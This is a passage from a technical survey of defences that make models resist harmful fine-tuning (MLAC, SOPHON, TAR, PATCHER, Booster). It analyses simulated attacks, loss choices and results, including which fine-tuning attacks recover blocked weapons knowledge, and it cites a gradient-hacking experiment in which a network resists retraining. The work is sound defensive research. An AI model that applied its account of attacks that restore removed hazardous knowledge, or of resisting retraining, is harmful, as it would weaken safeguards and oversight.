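The clearest evidence that simulating the attack helps comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who compared models trained with $K$ = 0, 4 and 16 inner steps. Training with zero steps is equivalent to censoring, apart from the calibration. Sixteen steps were enough to bring the attacker's accuracy close to that of a random network, even though the real attack could be more than 60 times as long.

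The one-parameter example can't explain that result, because there a block only adds a fixed number of steps to the attack. MLAC may have found a region of the kind that varying curvature allows. The small samples may also have helped. With at most 200 biographies, a long attack repeats the same examples many times, and further steps may eventually teach the network little that applies to new ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it can't show that a 16-step simulation protects against a long attack with plenty of data.

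The MLAC model kept the wanted skill. After fine-tuning on a few examples, it recognised professions better than ordinary BERT-tiny did. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this comparison favours MLAC, because its training already included the profession task. The result shows that one network can be good at recognising professions and hard to train to recognise gender. They left for later work the question of whether such a network can still learn other useful tasks.

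The choice of tasks also limits the result, because guessing one of two labels is much simpler than writing harmful text. The defender and the attacker used biographies from the same collection, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test related datasets. Nor did they test attacks that add small trainable modules to the network instead of changing its existing parameters.

The advantage a defence has to remove also varies a lot between tasks. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* compared models retrained to predict sensitive attributes with models trained from scratch. On one face dataset, the retrained model was up to 15.1 percentage points more accurate. On a health dataset, the difference ranged from −1.2 to 0.4 points, so a defence would have essentially no advantage to remove. Success on one pair of tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict success on another.

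### Larger models and longer simulations

The TAR paper adapted MLAC to the far larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the attacker's cross-entropy loss subtracted, as in the original, training diverged under various settings, much as the one-parameter example does when the weight is too large.

To keep training under control, they capped the blocked loss at the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the cap is about 11.76. A model that assigned equal probability to every token would have this loss, so training gives no reward for doing worse than random guessing.

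Even with the cap, the results were uneven. Fine-tuning attacks raised the adapted model's WMDP biology score from 31.2% to 50.6% on average, well below the undefended model's 70.5% but far above guessing. In chemistry, the score rose only from 29.9% to 33.6%. The model blocked on cybersecurity scored just 36.0% on the wanted subjects, compared with 60.7% for the TAR model. The TAR researchers were comparing a rival method with their own, and others might tune MLAC better. Still, the near-complete block on BERT-tiny did not carry over directly to a large model.

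One possible remedy is a longer simulated attack. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, simulates hundreds of steps and trains the model to keep giving safe answers afterwards. The paper supports this with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient. Suppose the real attack has $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, the simulated one has $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, and the two are otherwise the same. The relative error $\sigma$ is the difference between the gradient the defender uses and the one it should use, divided by the size of the latter. For a small enough learning rate $\eta$,

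$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the loss on harmful and safe answers, respectively, and $G$ bounds the size of the gradient on harmful answers relative to that on safe ones. The final $O(\eta^2)$ term covers smaller corrections. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the part that contains $T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}$. The other part remains even when the two lengths match, because PATCHER's update ignores how the starting parameters affect the course of the attack.

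In experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, simulating 50 attack steps gave no robust defence against PATCHER's standard attack of 2,000 steps. Results improved quickly as the simulation grew to 300 steps. With 300 steps, the attacked model complied with 18.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, compared with 56.0% for a model given only ordinary safety training.

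The paper presents this improvement as closely in line with the bound, but the bound falls too little to account for a large improvement by itself. Going from 50 to 300 steps reduces the gap to a 2,000-step attack by only about 13%, from 1,950 steps to 1,700, and leaves the other part of the bound unchanged. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step.

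The experiment is stronger evidence than the bound that the length of the simulated attack matters. It also suggests that MLAC's 16 simulated steps would not always be enough. PATCHER's 50 simulated steps were not enough against a 2,000-step attack, although that ratio of 1 to 40 favours the defender more than MLAC's 16 to 1,000. This comparison is rough, because the two tests used different models, tasks and losses.

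Beyond 300 steps, PATCHER's gains shrank. The paper suggests that the simulated and real attacks use different data, so their paths through the parameters drift apart as they get longer. If that is right, a developer can't make up for unrepresentative attack data just by simulating more steps.

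## Choosing the loss for the blocked task, and the shortcuts it invites

After simulating an attack, the developer has fine-tuned copies of the network and needs a loss that measures how badly they do on the blocked task. MLAC uses the obvious choice, the negative of the attacker's cross-entropy. This loss makes training unstable, and a network can reach a high cross-entropy while keeping the skill.

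### Why a negated loss is unstable

For each class, a classifier computes a score called a *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let $p$ be the probability of the right class and $z$ its logit. A small increase in $z$ raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. Cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d(-\ln p)}{dz} = -\frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = -(1-p)$$

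Ordinary training moves $p$ towards 1, where this gradient shrinks to zero. A defender who subtracts the loss moves $p$ towards 0, where the gradient is largest. Its size is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, so the push on the logit is almost ten times as strong once the model is already failing. Deng and colleagues point out that gradient descent needs a gradient that shrinks as training approaches its goal.

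*RIFT* (2026), a paper on training language models with bad examples, describes the problem in terms of the probability $p$. The gradient of the negated loss with respect to $p$ has size $1/p$, which is 100 at $p = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. In a softmax classifier, the factor $p(1-p)$ cancels most of this, so the gradient on the logit never exceeds 1. But that gradient does not fade as $p$ falls, and the negated loss has no minimum, so training keeps driving the logits apart. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) found that this can make weights and gradients grow without bound in simple feedforward networks. The weights also grew excessively when training combined the negated loss with an ordinary loss on data to retain.

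Deng and colleagues show five failed runs with negated cross-entropy. In some, the loss jumped abruptly and diverged, and in others the computation returned values that were not numbers. These examples show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

A cap on the loss, like the one the TAR researchers added to MLAC, stops the loss from growing without limit, but the network can still reach the cap by a shortcut.

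### High loss with the skill intact

Suppose the blocked task is to decide which of two genders a biography describes, and the network always gives the right answer a probability of 0.01. Its cross-entropy loss is 4.6, far above the 0.69 it would get by giving each gender a probability of 0.5. But the network still separates the two groups perfectly, which shows up as accuracy well below chance, and anyone can get a working classifier by swapping the labels.

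In the 2023 paper on MLAC, Henderson and colleagues call this a degenerate optimum and counter it by calibrating the simulated attacker's output. After each simulated step $k$, the algorithm takes the logits $z_k(x_i)$ for the scoring batch and looks for the matrix $W$ that makes the right labels $y_i$ most likely:

$$W_k = \underset{-1 \le W \le 1}{\arg\max} \sum_i \ln\, \mathrm{softmax}\big(W z_k(x_i)\big)_{y_i}$$

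It then computes the blocked loss from the adjusted logits. In the example, a matrix that swaps the two logits is enough to reduce the loss from 4.6 to 0.01, so the network can no longer keep the blocked loss high by reversing its labels. The permitted range also includes $W = 0$, which gives each label a probability of one half, so calibration also caps the loss on a batch at $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

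Calibration improved blocking only modestly on average across models trained with 0, 4 and 16 simulated steps. One possible reason is that MLAC also trains the attacker's head to lower the blocked loss, and a trained head can learn to undo a swap by itself.

The same shortcut exists with more than two classes. A network could always give the right class the lowest probability, and reversing the sign of every logit would then give that class the highest.

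### SOPHON's objective and its two loops

Deng and colleagues designed SOPHON around losses that training can minimise stably. They begin with a constrained problem. With $\ell_x$ for the loss on a single wanted example $x$, and $\varepsilon$ for the damage the developer will tolerate, it is

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[L_B(\phi(\theta))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\{0,\; \ell_x(\theta) - \ell_x(\theta_0)\}\big] < \varepsilon$$

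$\Phi$ is the collection of fine-tuning procedures. The constraint counts only examples on which the model got worse, so gains on some wanted examples can't offset losses on others. Because this problem is hard to solve, SOPHON replaces the constraint with a penalty of weight $\mu$, which does allow such offsetting:

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[L_B(\phi(\theta))\big] + \mu\, L_W(\theta)$$

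The algorithm approximates this by alternating between two loops, 800 times by default. The suppression loop works on the blocked task:

1. It draws settings for several simulated attacks. The learning rate is one of five values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, and the batch size is between 50 and 250. An attack starts either from the whole network or from the network with a new, random final layer.
2. It fine-tunes a copy of the network for each attack, for up to 50 rounds, changing all the parameters with the Adam optimiser.
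3. After every round it measures a blocking loss on separate blocked examples, and adds up the results over all rounds and copies.
4. It updates the original $\theta$ using a first-order approximation of the meta-gradient.

The reinforcement loop then makes an ordinary update on a batch of wanted examples to lower the usual loss. The number of loops of each kind and their separate learning rates set the balance in place of the weight $\mu$, which does not appear in the algorithm.

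MLAC trains a learning rate for its attacker, whereas SOPHON draws one at random. Drawing at random covers more settings, but some of the simulated attacks must be very weak. Deng and colleagues left a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ out of their own tests of SOPHON because it is too small for efficient training.

### Three losses that settle

For classification, SOPHON's *inverse cross-entropy* replaces $-\ln p$ with $-\ln(1-p)$. Over $n$ examples, with $p_i$ for the probability of the right class on example $i$, it is

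$$L_{\mathrm{ICE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln(1 - p_i)$$

The defender minimises this directly, without a minus sign. Its lowest value is 0, which it approaches as $p_i$ goes to 0. The gradient on the right class's logit is

$$\frac{d\big(-\ln(1-p)\big)}{dz} = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = p$$

so it fades as the defender succeeds:

| Probability of the right class | 0.9 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 4.605 |
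| Its gradient on the logit | −0.1 | −0.99 |
| Inverse cross-entropy | 2.303 | 0.010 |
| Its gradient on the logit | 0.9 | 0.01 |

This makes training stable, but it doesn't remove the label shortcut. With two classes, inverse cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the network confidently gives the wrong label. Starting some simulated attacks with a random final layer helps, because a new layer has no reversed labels.

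Some of SOPHON's results look like a remnant of this shortcut. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 1.4% after one pass and 1.0% after twenty. A network whose predictions didn't depend on the image would score 10%, so a score of 1% suggests that the network could still identify the right class well enough to avoid it.

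SOPHON's second loss for classifiers measures the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the uniform distribution and the network's output:

$$L_{\mathrm{KLU}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^C \ln\big(C\, p_{ij}\big)$$

The loss is 0 when $p_{ij}$, the probability of class $j$ on example $i$, equals $1/C$ for every class. The gradient on each logit is $p_{ij} - 1/C$, so it also shrinks to zero as the probabilities approach $1/C$. Predicting reversed labels no longer lowers the loss, because a confident wrong answer is as far from uniform as a confident right one.

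Divergence from uniform uses only the pictures, while inverse cross-entropy also needs their labels. For photographs of faces, Deng and colleagues argue that inverse cross-entropy with race labels targets racial profiling and could leave gender recognition intact, whereas divergence from uniform suppresses every classification task on faces. They infer this from the formulas and do not test it.

Image generation needs another loss, because a diffusion model has no classes. The model receives a picture with noise added and predicts the noise, and the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction $\hat\epsilon$ and the true noise $\epsilon$. Negating that loss causes the same trouble as before, since its gradient, $2(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)$, grows with the error. It also has an equivalent of label flipping. A model that predicted the exact opposite of the noise would have a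 large error, and an attacker could repair it by changing a sign. SOPHON's *denial-of-service loss* instead pushes the prediction towards zero:

$$L_{\mathrm{DoS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\hat\epsilon_i\|^2$$

Its gradient is $2\hat\epsilon$, which disappears as the prediction does. A prediction of zero removes no noise and contains no information about the picture.

Deng and colleagues used the two classification losses more than 200 times without seeing instability. The denial-of-service loss was also stable, but they show three failed runs with the negated squared error.

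### SOPHON's results

The main classifier, CAFormer, had learned ImageNette, ten easy classes from a large photograph collection. Deng and colleagues blocked five other datasets in turn. The table gives accuracy in percent after 20 passes of training on the blocked data, and the protected model's accuracy on ImageNette at release. The original model scored 99.6% on ImageNette.

| Blocked dataset | From scratch | Original model | SOPHON model | SOPHON model on ImageNette |
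|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 | 96.2 |
| CINIC (objects) | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 | 97.6 |
| STL (objects) | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 97.4 |
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 | 97.6 |
| SVHN (digits) | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 | 97.8 |

In each case the protected model ended far below a network trained from scratch, and protection lowered performance on the wanted task by 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, replacing the final layer did not help the attacker. Accuracy reached 10.4% when only the new layer was trainable and 13.3% when all layers were.

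The result also held for four other network designs, where fine-tuned accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended between 11.9% and 18.0%. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger networks may more easily keep one task while losing another. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy on ImageNette fell by 3.4 to 4.2 points for all five designs, although the largest had more than five times as many parameters as the smallest.

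The block was weaker against some settings. At a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, the protected model averaged 39.2% on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes, about the same as the original's 41.9%. Deng and colleagues regard this rate as too large for fine-tuning, since the original model also did poorly with it. But the standard deviation over five runs was 34.8 points, so at least one run must have ended far above the average, and an attacker needs only one good run. Together with the recovery to over 75% under Adam and Adadelta, this shows that the stable losses did not block fine-tuning under every optimiser.

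For image generation, the researchers trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and blocked CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The numbers are errors in predicting noise, so the defender wants them high on faces:

| Training on faces | Original model | SOPHON model | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.477 | 0.990 | – |
| After 1 pass | 0.457 | 0.913 | 0.614 |
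| After 5 passes | 0.449 | 0.892 | 0.511 |
| After 15 passes | 0.445 | 0.750 | 0.483 |

The protected model's error on its own pictures rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. Its starting error on faces fits the aim of the denial-of-service loss. The noise has a variance of 1, so a model that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of about 1.

After 20 passes, the error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch, and the model could hardly clean up a noisy face. But the error was still falling by about 0.009 per pass over the last five passes, so the experiment shows a long delay but doesn't settle whether the model would have caught up.

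### Raising the start or flattening the whole path

A stable loss can still reward the wrong kind of resistance. In the TAR experiments on weapons-related knowledge, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* compared two outer-loop losses over 750 defender updates. One was negated cross-entropy with a cap, and the other was negated *entropy*. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

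$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

With negated cross-entropy, the simulated attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell. The defender had raised the loss only at the start of the attack and left the later steps effective, much as in the one-parameter example. With negated entropy, the attacker's outputs eventually stayed close to uniform throughout the simulated run. The TAR paper describes the aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value.

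Maximising entropy and minimising SOPHON's divergence from uniform have the same optimum. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the short derivation. For $C$ options, the divergence of the output from the uniform distribution is

$$\sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{1/C} = \ln C - H$$

so minimising it is the same as maximising $H$. SOPHON measures the divergence in the reverse direction, from the uniform distribution to the output, and this affects how strongly training acts on a confident model. With two options at 0.99 and 0.01, SOPHON's gradient on the likelier option's logit is 0.49, while the entropy gradient is only about 0.05.

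The flat stretch extended past the 64 simulated steps. In a 1,000-step attack on the biology model, the entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps, and the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7. For a model treated with LLMU, which removes knowledge without simulating attacks, the loss took fewer than 20 steps to drop to the range where the knowledge returns. The TAR researchers later found a bug that made the order of the attack data overlap with the order used in training. After they fixed it, the flat stretch still lasted 500 steps, but results varied after that.

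The choice of loss gives little protection unless training simulates fine-tuning attacks. The TAR paper also tested a model trained only to maximise entropy on the biology texts, without simulated attacks. That model's WMDP biology score was 33.2% before fine-tuning attacks and 65.8% after them, close to the undefended model's 70.5%.

The formulas give no reason for an attacker to get stuck at a uniform output. When all 128,256 tokens are equally likely, the attacker's gradient on the correct token's logit is still $-(1 - 1/128{,}256)$, close to its maximum magnitude. Since the signal at the output is strong, whatever stops the learning must lie in how the rest of the network responds to it.

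### A network that could not be retrained

In a small experiment reported in the LessWrong post *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope (2021) tried to train a four-layer network to output 1 for every input and resist retraining to output $\sin(x)$. Each simulated retraining ran for 70 to 120 steps of plain gradient descent, and Pope computed the meta-gradient through all of them.

After 100,000 rounds of this, the network's output was still a flat line after 70 steps of retraining on the sine curve. Only the line's height changed, from about 1.68 to about 1. An untreated network's output began to bend towards the curve within 10 steps.

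Pope first attributed the resistance to enormous weights, some above 100,000, which would make ordinary steps too small to have much effect. A commenter, evhub, asked what would happen with 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps, and suspected that penalising large weights or searching over training settings would break the block. Pope then tried 10,000 steps with a learning rate 10,000 times higher, an optimiser that changes each weight in proportion to its size, and a penalty that brought the weights back to roughly normal size. The network still did not learn the curve, so the large weights could not be the cause.

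Another commenter, leogao, suspected dead activations. The network used ReLU, a common activation function that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every number reaching a ReLU layer is negative, the layer outputs zeros whatever the input, and no gradient passes back through it. Pope checked and found that this had happened before the final layer. Training could then change only the constant that the final layer adds to its output, so the line moved up and down but never bent.

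The network could represent only constant functions, so it had not acquired any resistance specific to sine curves. As leogao noted, a dead part of a network is protected only because the network isn't using it. Pope began a harder version, in which the network starts with $\sin(x)$ and must resist becoming constant, but posted no result in the discussion. None of the reported retraining attempts reset the dead layer.

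A retain loss rules out a completely dead network, because the wanted task needs a working path from input to output, but the network can still go dead on blocked inputs alone. It would then give the same answer to every blocked example, and two of SOPHON's results fit this pattern. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 19.6% in the first pass and was exactly 19.6% at every later check, with no variation between runs. On MNIST, it stayed at 11.3% for 15 passes. A network would get these scores if it ignored the pictures and always answered "1", the most common digit in both test sets.

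This is a conjecture about SOPHON, since Deng and colleagues do not report activations. The CIFAR-10 models can't have been completely dead, because Adam and Adadelta eventually retrained them. But a developer who sees a perfectly flat attack curve should check the activations and repeat the attack with the suspect layers reset.

### Matching the loss to the kind of failure

| Wanted failure | Suitable loss | Shortcut to check for |
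|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of one labelled task | Inverse cross-entropy | Reversed labels, accuracy below chance |
| Ignorance of a whole type of input | Divergence from uniform, or negated entropy | One constant answer, damage to related subjects |
| Refusal | Preference for refusals over harmful answers | Good scores on training pairs but harmful answers in use |
| Inability to generate certain images | Denial-of-service loss | Slow recovery under longer training |

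Entropy is the better supported choice for making a language model ignorant of a topic, though a uniform output goes beyond ignorance. A model with maximum entropy on biology texts can't predict even the common words in them, while a person who knows no biology can still finish an English sentence about cells. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses blocked text during pretraining, considers several alternatives. One is a truncated form of negated cross-entropy that stops acting on a token once its probability falls below the uniform level. This keeps the loss bounded without forcing the whole output to be uniform.

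Entropy does not suit refusal, because a refusal is a fluent and predictable piece of text. For this task, the TAR researchers used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which compares two answers to the same request. With $r$ for a refusal, $h$ for a harmful answer, $\pi$ for the probability that the attacked model gives an answer and $\pi_0$ for the original model's, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_0(r)} - \ln\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi_0(h)}\right]\right)$$

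$\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The loss can't fall below 0, and its gradient fades as the gap in favour of the refusal widens, so it avoids the instability of negated cross-entropy. But because it depends only on that gap, a model can lower the loss by making both answers unlikely, as long as the harmful one falls further, and then produce some other answer when a user makes the request.

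By the end of TAR's training, the model preferred the refusal in nearly all pairs throughout the simulated attacks. But at release it complied with 31.4% of HarmBench requests, about twice the ordinary model's rate, and real fine-tuning attacks roughly doubled that figure. A developer who uses a preference loss therefore has to test the answers the model writes.

For image generation, the denial-of-service loss has the clearest target, a prediction of no noise, and needs only examples of the blocked images. The evidence for it comes only from small images and two sets of faces.

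## Making the method affordable for large language models

Simulating an attack requires many extra training steps for every update the defender makes, and computing the exact meta-gradient means backpropagating through all of them. MLAC could do this on a very small language model. For models with billions of parameters, researchers approximated the meta-gradient and looked for ways to run fewer or shorter attacks.

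### The cost of an exact meta-gradient

The exact meta-gradient for an attack of $K$ steps contains a matrix of second derivatives, $H_k$, for every step. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each matrix would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Software therefore never writes the matrices out. It starts with the gradient at the end of the attack and corrects it one step at a time, going backwards:

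$$v_K = \nabla L_B(\theta_K), \qquad v_k = v_{k+1} - \alpha H_k v_{k+1}$$

The final result, $v_0$, is the meta-gradient. Computing the product $H_k v_{k+1}$ doesn't require the full matrix, but each product takes at least as much work as an ordinary gradient. The backward pass therefore takes at least as much computation as the attack.

Memory is the bigger problem. Each correction needs the parameters as they were at that step, so the software must store or recompute every intermediate version of the model. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, so the 64 copies from a 64-step attack take 1,024 GB. The eight graphics processors (GPUs) used for TAR had 640 GB in total. This estimate leaves out the intermediate results inside the network and the running averages that an optimiser such as AdamW keeps for each parameter.

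### The first-order approximation

The approximation starts by writing the attacked parameters as the original ones plus a displacement:

$$\theta_K = \theta + \Delta(\theta), \qquad \Delta(\theta) = -\alpha \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla L_B(\theta_k)$$

By the chain rule, the exact meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_K) = \left(I + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla L_B(\theta_K)$$

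The derivative of $\Delta$ describes how the attack would change course if it started somewhere slightly different, and it contains all the second derivatives. The first-order approximation treats $\Delta$ as a fixed vector, so this derivative becomes zero:

$$\nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_K) \approx \nabla L_B(\theta_K)$$

The defender runs the attack, computes an ordinary gradient at the end, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. The defender doesn't need to keep anything from the steps in between.

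The one-parameter example shows how large the error can be. Ten attack steps at a learning rate of 0.1 shrink the distance to the blocked optimum to $0.9^{10}$, or 0.349, of its starting value, so the approximate gradient is $0.349(x-1)$. The exact gradient is $0.122(x-1)$. It has a second factor of 0.349 because a small change in the starting point moves the end point by only 0.349 times as much. The approximation therefore has the right sign but is 2.9 times as large as the exact gradient.

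A first-order gradient that is too large acts like a larger blocking weight. With a weight of 4, exact gradients settle at $x = -0.95$. First-order gradients with the same weight push $x$ away without limit, because $4 \times 0.349$ is greater than 1. For first-order gradients to settle at $-0.95$, the defender would have to reduce the weight to about 1.4.

The approximate gradient can also point in the wrong direction. If the attacker's learning rate were 1.5, a single step would overshoot the blocked optimum, and the approximate gradient would have the wrong sign. With many parameters, the error can be subtler. Suppose each attack step removes 10% of the distance along a steep direction and 1% along a shallow one. After ten steps, the exact factors are 0.122 and 0.818, while the approximate ones are 0.349 and 0.904. The approximation gives too much relative weight to the steep direction,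 where the attacker recovers fastest.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, the paper on PATCHER, gives a limit for this error. If the curvature of the attacker's loss is at most $M$, and $\alpha M$ is below 1, the relative error after $T$ steps is at most

$$(1 - \alpha M)^{-T} - 1$$

In the one-parameter example, the relative error reaches this limit exactly, at 1.87 after ten steps. A relative error below 1 guarantees that a small enough update improves the result after the attack. In the example, this guarantee covers only the first six attack steps, although the gradient still points in the right direction after ten. For attacks of 64 or 300 steps on a real network, the defender has to test whether the approximation works.

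### How TAR works

The method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* has two phases. In the first, the developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist fine-tuning. For weapons-related knowledge, the researchers used random mapping, which assigns a fixed random vector to each token. Training then aligns the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers passed between layers, with those vectors whenever the model reads blocked text. An ordinary language-modelling loss on wanted text limits the damage to wanted skills.

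The second phase trains the model against simulated attacks. Each update goes like this:

1. The algorithm draws a batch of blocked text for scoring, which the simulated attackers never train on.
2. It draws one of the simulated attackers and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.
3. At regular points during the attack, for example every four steps, it computes the blocking loss on the scoring batch. For weapons-related knowledge, this is negated entropy.
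4. It computes the gradient of each of these losses at the attacked parameters and averages the gradients into $g_{\mathrm{TR}}$.
5. It computes the gradient $g_{\mathrm{retain}}$ of the retain loss at the original parameters, on a batch of wanted text.
6. It discards the copy and updates the original parameters with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, g_{\mathrm{TR}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\, g_{\mathrm{retain}}\big)$$

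The retain weight was always 1. The blocking weight was 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry.

A *straight-through estimate*, another name for the first-order approximation, applies the gradient computed at the attacked parameters to the original ones. It treats the attack as if it had only added a constant to the parameters. This also lets the defender simulate attacks that software can't differentiate, since the estimate needs only the resulting parameters.

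The retain loss has two parts. With $\theta_{G_0}$ for the model at the end of the first phase and $h_\theta(x)$ for the hidden states on a wanted text $x$, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta, x) + \big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

$L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss. The other term penalises any change in the model's hidden states on wanted text. This constrains the model much more tightly, because each position has thousands of target values in every layer instead of a single target token.

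### What TAR costs to train

TAR gets all its shorter attacks from one 64-step run. Separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 steps in total. Attacks taken from one run are not independent, so they give the defender less variety than separate runs would.

Even with this saving, each update needs 64 gradients for the attack, 16 for scoring every fourth step and one for the wanted text. The 750 updates for each weapons-related field therefore need about 61,000 gradients. Shorter simulations would need fewer gradients but give weaker protection. The TAR researchers tried 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps, and each increase kept the attacker's loss high for longer during a 1,000-step attack.

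The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. To fit the training into memory, they split the parameters, gradients and optimiser data across the GPUs, and moved the defender's optimiser data to the computer's main memory before each attack. They also computed the gradient of each scoring loss separately and added it to a running total. A common way to implement first-order meta-learning is to add up the losses and compute one combined gradient, which uses more memory because it keeps the calculations for every scored step at once. The paper does not give the training time.

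### TAR's own results from 2024

The TAR researchers tested their models with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. They ran each attack three times, for 500 steps each time. The attacks varied the training data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Some used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each weight matrix.

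The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP questions, averaged over all attacks, and on MMLU subjects unrelated to the blocked field. Random guessing would score 25%. The results are the researchers' own and include corrections they made after first publishing the paper.

| Blocked field | Undefended model | TAR at release | TAR after attacks | LLMU after attacks | Wanted subjects, undefended | Wanted subjects, TAR |
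|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Of the tested methods that remove knowledge without simulating attacks, LLMU resisted attacks best. On average, an attacker recovered 22% of the undefended model's advantage over guessing in biology, 17% in cybersecurity and 9% in chemistry. But LLMU also lowered scores on wanted subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 percentage points.

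Averaging the attack results makes the defense look stronger than it would be against a real attacker, who would keep the best run. Two of the biology attacks were also unlikely to do much because they trained only on harmless text. Another twenty used the same collection of biology text as the simulated attackers, and only two used biology text that was new to the model. The researchers acknowledge that protection was uneven against LoRA and some unusual learning rates.

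The choice of simulated attackers had a large effect. An earlier version was trained without attackers that combine harmless text with biology text, and two test attacks of this kind raised its biology score to an average of 58.7%. After the researchers added such attackers to the training, the average for those two attacks fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The researchers see this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but the earlier version had still failed against a kind of attack missing from its training.

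Tests of different versions of the biology model show what each part of the method contributes:

| Version | Wanted subjects | Biology at release | Biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both, blocking weight 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Both, blocking weight 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

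Nearly all the resistance comes from the simulated attacks. Without random mapping, though, the model scored 47.3% at release and less after fine-tuning, so an attacker would get the best score by not fine-tuning it. A blocking weight of 1 also gave most of the protection. Raising the weight to 4 lowered the biology score after attacks by another 4.7 points, but it also lowered the score on the wanted subjects by 7.8 points.

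The researchers also adapted SOPHON to the same language model. The resulting model scored only 28.3% on biology after attacks, but it also scored only 27.2% on wanted subjects, so it had lost nearly all its skills. Extensive tuning did not produce a usable model. SOPHON had worked on small image classifiers, but this version did not work on the language model.

For refusal, TAR needed only 100 updates, with a blocking weight of 0.1. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations for another 100 steps to restore some of its ability. The result was much weaker than for weapons-related knowledge. Compared with ordinary refusal training, TAR lowered compliance after attacks by only 8.6 percentage points, and it lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by a language model, from 8.1 to 6.3.

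### Booster and the single harmful step

The simulation that needs the least compute has just one step. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses one to protect companies that fine-tune models on their customers' behalf. The attacker can slip harmful examples into the uploaded data, but the company keeps the parameters and runs the training, so this attacker is much more limited than someone who holds an open-weight model.

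Booster adds a penalty to the ordinary safety-training loss. With $L_{\text{align}}$ for the safety loss, $L_B$ for the loss on harmful answers and $r$ for the length of the step, the objective is

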